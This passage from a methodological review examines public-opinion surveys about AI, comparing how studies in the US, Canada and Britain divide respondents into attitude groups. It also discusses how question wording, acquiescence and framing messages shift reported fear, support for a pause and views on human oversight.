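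The analysis was otherwise careful. The researchers used survey weights, started the software from 500 random guesses and reported an entropy of 0.82, calculated the usual way, which means that most people fit one group fairly clearly. They also tested the method's assumption that answers are independent within each group, and found that it failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Rafe and colleagues consider this normal for questions that share an answer scale. This dependence may also be why adding groups kept improving the fit.

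### Correcting for people in the wrong group

When software assigns each person to their most likely group, it puts some people in the wrong one, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 70% of one and 50% of the other call speeding a major problem. If the software puts a tenth of each group in the other, the figures become 68% (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50) and 52%, so the 20-point difference shrinks to 16.

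Rafe and colleagues used the Bolck–Croon–Hagenaars method to correct for this. The method uses the model's estimates of how often members of each group are placed in each of the others to estimate what the figures would be without those errors. Rafe and colleagues estimated that the software had placed 86% of Concerned Pragmatists and 95% of the AI Ambivalent correctly. Mendelová's second analysis of the AIMS data did not include this correction. The correction can't help if the researchers chose the wrong number of groups.

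They used the method to compare the groups' views on road safety, which Pew had asked about in the same survey. The groups more concerned about AI generally also rated road hazards as more serious. On a scale from 1 (a major problem) to 3 (not a problem), the average rating for drivers distracted by mobile phones was 1.19 in the Extreme Alarm group and 1.20 among Concerned Pragmatists, but 1.39 among Moderate Skeptics and 1.45 among the AI Ambivalent.

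Rafe and colleagues think both kinds of concern come from people's underlying worldviews. Some people may instead choose strong answers on any subject. The data fit either explanation, because the strongest answer about every road hazard was also the most worried one. A question whose strongest answer is reassuring, such as how safe people feel at home, would help distinguish the two. Either way, the groups reflect more than what people think about AI.

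The pattern broke on one road question, where the Moderate Skeptics rather than the Extreme Alarm group rated human drivers most favourably compared with AI. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to the Moderate Skeptics' distrust of AI, which they describe as the second highest of any group. But two other groups distrusted AI more in their own figures, so trust doesn't explain the result.

### Who belongs to the groups

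Demographic traits did little to predict which group people belonged to. Rafe and colleagues report odds, meaning the chance of being in one group divided by the chance of being a Concerned Pragmatist. Men had about twice the odds of women of being AI Ambivalent. Compared with people aged 30 to 49, those aged 65 and over had half the odds of being AI Ambivalent and 30% lower odds of Extreme Alarm, so they were more likely to be Concerned Pragmatists. Black respondents had 40% higher odds of Extreme Alarm than white respondents, and Hispanic respondents had 64% higher odds of being AI Ambivalent.

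Being a Republican multiplied the odds of Extreme Alarm by 1.20, but each step from liberal towards conservative multiplied them by 0.90. A conservative Republican therefore had about the same odds as an otherwise similar liberal Democrat (1.20 × 0.90² ≈ 0.97), so the researchers' description of Republicans as more prone to Extreme Alarm is misleading on its own.

Politics mattered more in Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. In November 2023, they surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's opt-in panel and analysed the 5,027 with complete data. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, then predicted what would happen when a company adopted such a tool. Eight questions covered the company's profits, demand for its products, their quality and price, workers' skills, inequality between workers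 in the same occupation, wages and hiring. The four groups were:

- **Substituters (37.5%)** expected companies to profit while workers lost jobs and pay and customers got worse products at higher prices.
- **Complementers (33.5%)** expected AI to make workers better at their jobs and to improve products, though they also tended to expect higher prices and less hiring.
- **Uncertains (17%)** mostly answered "don't know".
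- **Skeptics (12%)** expected AI to change little.

The researchers chose four because adding more groups brought smaller improvements in fit.

In the United States, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. In Canada, they were more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with ties to trade unions. Expecting AI to replace workers evidently isn't tied to the left or the right. It can fit the politics of whichever party already represents people who feel threatened by economic change.

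The American pattern may have shifted since then. Borwein and colleagues note that the Trump administration has allied with the big AI companies, and polls in 2025 and 2026 found more concern among Democrats than Republicans. They still expect many Republican voters to see AI as a threat to jobs, and suggest that the party could redirect that worry towards immigration. Substituters were already more likely than Complementers to favour cutting immigration, taxing AI and regulating it, while Complementers preferred education and retraining.

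*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares the views of 1,100 local politicians in Canada with those of 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often expected AI to complement workers, while the public was more likely to expect it to replace them.

Nobody yet knows whether these groups last. Magistro will survey 2,000 Americans in each of four waves over 18 months to find out, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*.

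### Groups in Britain and elsewhere

The most detailed recent segmentation from outside North America is British. For Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in November and December 2025. Stone used latent class analysis to group people by their concern and excitement about AI, their trust, whether they thought it was moving too fast, and who they thought would gain from it:

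| Group | Share | More concerned than excited | Margin calling human oversight important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | +74 points |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | +58 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | +69 |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | +28 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | +60 |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | +43 |

The last column is the share who thought it important for a person to oversee decisions that affect other people, minus the share who didn't.

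An earlier study of California found almost the same groups. *Mapping California's AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* (Stone, 2025) reports 19% Alarmed Populists, 14% Market Optimists, 23% Hopeful Regulators, 14% Pragmatic Skeptics and 30% Cautiously Disengaged. The survey had 1,400 respondents, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI*.

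Alarmed Populists make up 19% of Californians and 19.5% of Britons, but the two analyses weren't independent, so the match is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be. Stone found that the British groups closely resembled the Californian ones and then kept the Californian structure, except for splitting the disengaged group in two. He chose six groups based on BIC and on how easy they were to interpret. The test would be stronger if researchers who had never seen the Californian results analysed the British answers.

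Other studies outside the United States divided people by something other than their views on AI. In *Will AI Take My Job?*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) studied fear of losing jobs to AI and robots among more than 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries. They grouped people by their answers on other subjects, and the groups differed only slightly in fear of AI. *Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Use and Evaluation of AI in the Workplace* compares 1,987 German workers by occupational class. This comparison can show whether managers and manual workers disagree about AI, but not whether workers fall into distinct groups based on their opinions.

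### Is about 30% of the public highly alarmed?

The table compares the most worried group in each study. The last column shows how large that group would be if all the groups in its study were the same size.

| Study | Survey year | Groups | Most worried group | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, US | 2020 | 5 | Negative, 33% | 20% |
| Mendelová, US (AIMS) | 2021 | 3 | Strong agreers, 30% | 33% |
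| Borwein and colleagues, US and Canada | 2023 | 4 | Substituters, 37.5% | 25% |
| Rafe and colleagues, US | 2024 | 4 | Extreme Alarm, 29% | 25% |
| Stone, California | 2025 | 5 | Alarmed Populists, 19% | 20% |
| Stone, UK | 2025 | 6 | Alarmed Populists, 19.5% | 17% |

The groups of roughly 30% in three studies are weak evidence for a fixed block of alarmed people. When a survey divides respondents into three or four groups, the average group contains 33% or 25% of them, so a group of about 30% would be unremarkable on any topic. In four of the six studies, the most worried group is within five percentage points of the size it would be if all groups were equal. The two exceptions, Bao's Negative group and Borwein's Substituters, are the least clearly alarmed, since a person can think that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, or that it will eliminate jobs, without being especially frightened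 of it.

The size of an alarmed group also depends on where the software sets the boundary between groups. In Rafe's analysis, Extreme Alarm differs from the Concerned Pragmatists mainly in usually answering "extremely concerned" rather than "very concerned". Together they make up 72% of adults. When the researchers left out one question at a time, four groups still appeared, but a group's share could change by as much as 8.5 points. The published margin of error for the 29%, about 1.4 points either way, therefore greatly understates its uncertainty.

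In Britain, 69% of adults were more concerned than excited, and 55% of those, or 38% of all adults, were "much more" concerned. That is about twice the size of the Alarmed Populists, so at least 18% of British adults must have been much more concerned than excited but ended up in another group.

The studies cover different years and countries, so differences between their results could reflect real differences in public opinion. But the size of the most worried group doesn't seem to be a good measure of public worry. Pew found that concern among Americans rose sharply between 2021 and 2024, yet this group was about as large in the 2024 analysis as in the earlier AIMS survey.

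*Heterogeneity in AI attitudes, anxiety, and acceptance* sorted the same psychology students and trainee psychotherapists into groups more than once, and the results depended heavily on the questions. On general attitudes towards AI, it found four groups, with 12% of people in the negative one. On anxiety about their jobs, it found three, with 37.4% in the highly anxious one. Students and trainees aren't typical of the public, but that can't explain a threefold difference within the same sample.

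### Different kinds of people or different amounts of worry

Rafe and colleagues' results suggest that Americans mostly vary along a single line from low to high concern, although the researchers conclude that they don't. Three of their four groups correspond to neighbouring answers on the same scale ("extremely", "very" and "somewhat" concerned), and the fourth consists mostly of people who are less concerned. Distrust of AI and support for regulation also fall steadily from the first group to the third. The researchers compared models with one to seven groups, but didn't compare them with a model in which people differ only in how concerned they are.

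About 27% of the Extreme Alarm group did not say they were more concerned than excited about AI, even though the group was extremely concerned about almost every risk. Some of them may resemble the people Bao and colleagues called ambivalent, who expected AI to do a great deal of both harm and good.

Surveys that ask about more than risk make it easier to distinguish groups that are similarly worried but differ in other ways. In Britain, Pragmatic Sceptics and Disengaged Traditionalists were almost equally likely to be concerned (81% and 83%), but 82% of the Sceptics had used AI, compared with 31% of the Traditionalists. Their politics also differed. 40% of the Sceptics chose the Green Party, while 40% of the Traditionalists chose the right-wing party Reform UK.

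Even so, that doesn't prove the public contains six separate kinds of people. In any crowd, some people are tall and thin and others are short and heavy, with no natural borders between them. Software could still divide the crowd into six groups by height and weight. It could do the same with survey answers about the risks and benefits of AI, even if opinions on both vary smoothly.

People without an opinion are more plausibly a distinct group, because having no view isn't a point on a scale of worry. Borwein's Uncertains were 17% of respondents and Britain's Uncertain Middle was 11%, and Mendelová found similar groups in responses to two other sets of AIMS statements. Such a group can appear only if the survey lets people say they don't know. The six questions about risks in Rafe's analysis didn't offer that option, which may be why no uncertain group appeared.

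Group names make the studies look more alike, or more different, than they are. Borwein's Skeptics doubt that AI will change much, whereas Britain's Pragmatic Sceptics use AI heavily and worry about it. Rafe's Moderate Skeptics are somewhat concerned about everything. Bao's Ambivalent group sees high risks and high benefits, while Rafe's Ambivalent group is the least concerned in that study.

### Which studies asked about human control

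None of these other studies grouped people by their views on human control of AI. Bao and colleagues used risks and benefits, Borwein and colleagues used economic effects, and Rafe's question about regulation was about what governments should require, not whether AI should obey people. Rafe's and Borwein's questions also didn't separate harm to oneself from harm to one's country or to future generations. Their results therefore can't confirm the AIMS group whose members feared for others but not for themselves, or the group that rejected every statement about harm but still wanted AI to be subservient.

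The British question about human oversight comes closest, though Stone used it only to describe the groups after forming them. In all six groups, more people called oversight important than unimportant. The margin was 43 points among the Market Optimists, although only 27% of them were more concerned than excited. So the British survey, like AIMS, includes people who aren't especially worried about AI but want humans to supervise it.

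More concerned groups didn't always support oversight more strongly. The Uncertain Middle were more than twice as likely as the Market Optimists to be concerned, yet their margin in favour of oversight was 15 points smaller, perhaps because people without a firm view of AI are also unsure how to supervise it. The question covered only oversight, not obedience or moral rank.

Pew's August 2024 survey also asked whether people wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Researchers could compare those answers across Rafe's four groups to see whether even the least concerned Americans want more control.

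## Experiments that change the wording or the message

When researchers sort the public into groups, the size of the most worried group depends partly on the questions they choose. The same is true of ordinary survey percentages. The best way to measure this effect is to give two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of one sample. The halves differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the wording must be the cause.

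Few experiments have tested how changing the wording or the message affects people's answers about fear of AI. Most of the evidence comes from comparing separate surveys, which also differ in who took part, when they answered and what other questions they saw. These comparisons can show that answers change easily, but they can't isolate the cause.

### The same statements in a survey about AI safety

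The AIMS supplement of May to July 2023 comes close to an experiment on context. Pauketat and colleagues recruited its 1,099 respondents the same way as for that spring's main survey and repeated some statements word for word. But the supplement began with AI's risks, safety and development, before the moral questions, so that the moral questions wouldn't influence the answers on safety.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* gives the results of both surveys for three proposed bans, which had the same wording each time:

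| Support for a global ban on developing... | Main survey, Apr–May 2023 | Supplement, May–July 2023 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI | 61.5% | 69.5% | +8.0 points |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% | +5.3 points |
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% | +4.5 points |

Each difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all three. Support for banning sentient AI rose about twice as much in the few weeks between these two surveys as it had in the 17 months between the main surveys of 2021 and 2023.

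The safety questions may have caused the increase by reminding people of the dangers. But while the supplement was running, the news also covered a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so some people may have supported bans because of the news rather than the questionnaire.

The supplement also included the three harm statements, and Pauketat and colleagues conclude that Americans are "very concerned with personal, national, and existential threats from AI". The safety questions could have raised agreement with these statements too. An 8-point shift, like the one for sentient AI, would raise the share of people expecting personal harm from 58.7% in the main survey to about 67%. Both sets of answers are public, so researchers can check whether agreement rose. If it did, the gap between harm to oneself and harm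 to others may not have changed, because all three harm statements appeared in the same context.

A change of pollster can have an even larger effect. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), AI Impacts' list of polls, last updated in January 2024, includes three that asked Americans about the extinction statement in the summer of 2023. Agreement was 55% in a YouGov poll, 59% in a poll by the think tank Rethink Priorities and 70% in a poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI. The polls used the same statement but different samples and questionnaires, and their results were up to 15 points apart.

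### What the word "sentient" adds

Pauketat and colleagues dropped the word "sentient" from ten moral statements when they moved them to the supplement. Agreement was lower without the word in every case, by an average of about 12 points. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* gives all ten comparisons, including these:

| Statement | About all AIs (supplement) | About sentient AIs (main survey) | Difference |
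|---|---|---|---|
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% | 18.9 points |
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% | 15.7 points |
| They deserve respect | 55.7% | 71.1% | 15.4 points |
| They should have legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 points |
| I would consider joining a demonstration against their mistreatment | 29.3% | 35.6% | 6.3 points |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 points |

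Only the last difference is small enough to be chance. Perhaps "exploitation" already suggests a victim who can suffer, so "sentient" adds little.

These were different people answering different questionnaires, and those in the supplement had just been considering whether AI would drive humanity extinct. That could have reduced their sympathy for any AI, sentient or not. One statement helps to test this because it never contained the word "sentient". In 2021, 30.3% agreed that the welfare of AIs is among the world's most important social issues, and agreement hadn't changed significantly by spring 2023. In the supplement, 29.8% agreed.

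If the safety questions had made people much less sympathetic, agreement with that statement should have fallen too. So most of the 12 points probably come from the word "sentient". Several unchanged statements would have made the test more convincing, since opinions on a statement this demanding may be hard to shift in any context.

The result matters for the subservience statement because roughly half of the main survey's respondents saw it after questions about how to treat sentient AIs. Some respondents may have pictured a being with feelings, and others a program. Asking a random half of respondents whether "robots/AIs" should be subservient, and the other half about "sentient robots/AIs", would show whether the 80% majority depends on what people picture.

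### From "I feel afraid" to an open question

Three polls from 2023 suggest that the share of Americans who say they fear AI depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 55% of voters agreed with the statement "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence". In June, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on them or on society, and 32% said at least "a fair amount". When Fox News asked voters in May for their reaction to AI in their own words, 16% gave an answer along the lines of afraid, scared or dangerous, according to AI Impacts.

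None of these figures is the true level of fear, because a person can be afraid of AI when a pollster brings it up but seldom think about it otherwise. The open question probably underestimates fear, since someone who is afraid of AI may mention something else first. But only the first poll would support a headline saying that most Americans are afraid of AI.

The differences are larger still for human extinction. About 48% of respondents to the AIMS supplement who had an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause it. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) instead asked about set periods. They estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely in the next 10 years and 22% in the next 50. The AIMS statement had no time limit, which explains some of the difference, but "moderately likely" is a lower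 bar than "likely", which should have made the difference smaller.

Polls that ask for a numerical probability also get different results. In March 2023, the polling company Public First asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 100 years and offered six answers, two of them below 1%. The median answer was 1%. In June, the median in Rethink Priorities' poll was a 15% chance by 2100. Few people have a figure in mind, so they may take the list of answers as a guide to what is reasonable.

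A proposed pause in AI development drew majority support in most polls, but the size of the majority varied with the arguments people read first:

| Poll in 2023 | Arguments or question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | For a pause | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 11 April | Modified question | 58% | 23% |
| Elsey and Moss, April | For and against | 51% | 25% |
| AIMS supplement, May–July | For a pause | 69.1% | – |
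| AIMS supplement, May–July | Against a pause | 65.9% | – |

One of the two AIMS questions mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and the other mentioned critics who expected enormous benefits from AI research. Support was only 3 points lower after the critics' argument, but the questionnaire contained both questions, so people may have stuck to their first answer. The separate polls suggest that one-sided arguments have a larger effect, but those polls also differed in their samples.

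Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in all three polls with figures for both. That finding is much more reliable than any single estimate of how many Americans want a pause.

### Agreeing with both sides

Respondents may acquiesce out of politeness, or because it takes effort to think of reasons to disagree. A statement such as "AI may be harmful to me personally" also makes it easy to think of examples of harm, without mentioning the opposing view.

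The supplement included two opposite statements, which make it possible to estimate the effect. The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 71% agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. These figures add up to 108%, so they can't both be right. If the same people had an opinion on both statements, at least 8% agreed with both. The share could be higher, because anyone who disagreed with both would have lowered the total.

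Some of these people may have missed the word "oppose". Either way, true support was probably between 63%, the share who disagreed with the opposing statement, and 71%. The 8-point difference is fairly typical. In a 2010 chapter on questionnaire design, the survey methodologists Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser put the average effect of acquiescence at about 10 percentage points, based on many studies that compared responses to statements with responses to their opposites or to forced-choice questions.

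Taking 10 points off each AIMS result is a rough but fairly severe test:

| AIMS result, of those with an opinion | Published | After subtracting 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| May be harmful to me personally (2023) | 58.7% | 48.7% |
| May be harmful to people in the USA (2023) | 70.4% | 60.4% |
| May be harmful to future generations (2023) | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Should be subservient (2021) | 80.1% | 70.1% |

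Of the four majorities, only the one expecting possible harm to themselves disappears. Acquiescence also can't create the gap between expected harm to oneself and to others, because people who agree with everything answer both questions the same way. If 8% of respondents in 2023 did this, excluding them would widen the gap between harm to oneself and harm to future generations from 16.0 to 17.4 points.

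### A balanced version of the four statements

Pollsters often offer both sides of a question to reduce acquiescence, but balanced questions can also produce conflicting results. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. Elsey and Moss found the reverse in April, when nearly half expected more good and 31% expected more harm. Half of Monmouth's respondents chose neither side, compared with about a fifth of Elsey and Moss's. Monmouth interviewed people by phone and Elsey and Moss surveyed them online, so the answer options may explain only part of the difference.

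The harm statements are awkward to balance for another reason. The opposite of "may be harmful" is "will not be harmful", and hardly anyone can be sure of that. A fairer version would ask how likely serious harm is:

| AIMS statement | Possible balanced question |
|---|---|
| May be harmful to me personally | How likely or unlikely is AI to do you serious harm in your lifetime? |
| May be harmful to people in the USA | How likely or unlikely is AI to do serious harm to a typical American adult in their lifetime? |
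| May be harmful to future generations | How likely or unlikely is AI to do serious harm to a typical person born 50 years from now? |
| Should be subservient to humans | Should AI always follow human instructions, or should it sometimes be able to refuse them? |

The first three questions would have equal numbers of "likely" and "unlikely" answer options. Half the respondents would see the options in reverse order, in case people favour the first one they read. The fourth question covers only obedience, so human control would need a separate question.

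The AIMS researchers could keep their results comparable over time by giving the original statements to a random half of respondents and the new questions to the rest. With about 550 people in each half, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 8 points or more. They would need around 1,500 in each to detect 5 points reliably. Another group could rate reversed versions of the original harm statements ("AI will not be harmful to me personally"), which would help to separate people's tendency to agree with any statement from the effect of asking about serious harm.

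### Replacing "AI" with "robots"

Respondents to AIMS read about "robots/AIs", a term that might make people think of metal soldiers rather than software. A 2018 experiment provides some evidence that the choice of term matters little. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveyed 2,000 Americans and randomly varied whether they read that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that the term made no difference to agreement, even after the researchers allowed for people who didn't answer. The share answering "don't know" was 11.4% for AI, 13.3% for AI and robots, and 9.6% for robots.

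Because this was an experiment, differences between samples can't explain the result. But the question was unlikely to show an effect of wording, since 83% agreed and only 5% disagreed. Almost anyone who thinks a technology matters can agree that it needs careful management. The terms "AI" and "robots" could still affect whether people expect harm, especially now that millions use AI to write and search but few own a robot that does more than clean the floor.

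Another experiment by Zhang and Dafoe tested which technologies people associated with the terms AI, automation, machine learning and robotics, so it can't show whether one term frightens people more than another.

### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Researchers can also change what people read before they answer a question. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group.

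The researchers say openly that they wanted to know how to build public demand for regulation. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which commissioned earlier research on the same subject, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They consider the risk of extinction real, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, so a test by people who favour a different one would be useful.

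They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might not work. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The first reason doesn't fit all of their evidence, because news reports of suicides linked to AI are also reminders of death. They note that online searches about AI regulation, which had been close to zero, rose in late August 2025 after such reports. The third reason fits better, since a parent can imagine losing a child far more easily than the end of humanity.

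Trippenbach and colleagues also describe two groups that seemed particularly receptive and more likely to take civic action, the Tech-Positive Urbanites and the World Guardians. The groups come from a separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Judging by the first group's name, people can like technology and still be willing to campaign about its risks.

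That is one reason not to treat the message results as a measure of fear. A message could frighten people but leave them feeling that nothing can be done, or make them a little worried about something they know how to act on. In the five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but in the AIMS supplement, 72% of Americans with an opinion agreed that AI safety is one of the world's most important issues. It is easier to agree that an issue is important when the question doesn't ask people to rank it against others.

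The success of messages about children also makes it harder to separate harm to oneself from harm to others. Parents may care about harm to their own children more than harm to themselves, but in AIMS those children come under "future generations". The message tests suggest that a danger to particular young people motivates the public more than a danger to everyone.

News headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, in three preregistered experiments involving 10,800 people. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which tested some critics' worry that stories about extinction distract the public from present harms. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic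 risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with the message tests, because warnings of extinction can raise concern about extinction and still be a poor way to get people to act. The experiments also make it more plausible that news coverage contributed to the rise in perceived threat between 2021 and 2023, since they show that headlines can change people's answers. But people answered soon after reading, and an effect that lasts a few minutes wouldn't explain a change in opinion over 17 months. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers could show the same headlines to randomly assigned groups and ask them to respond to the AIMS harm statements that day and again a month later.
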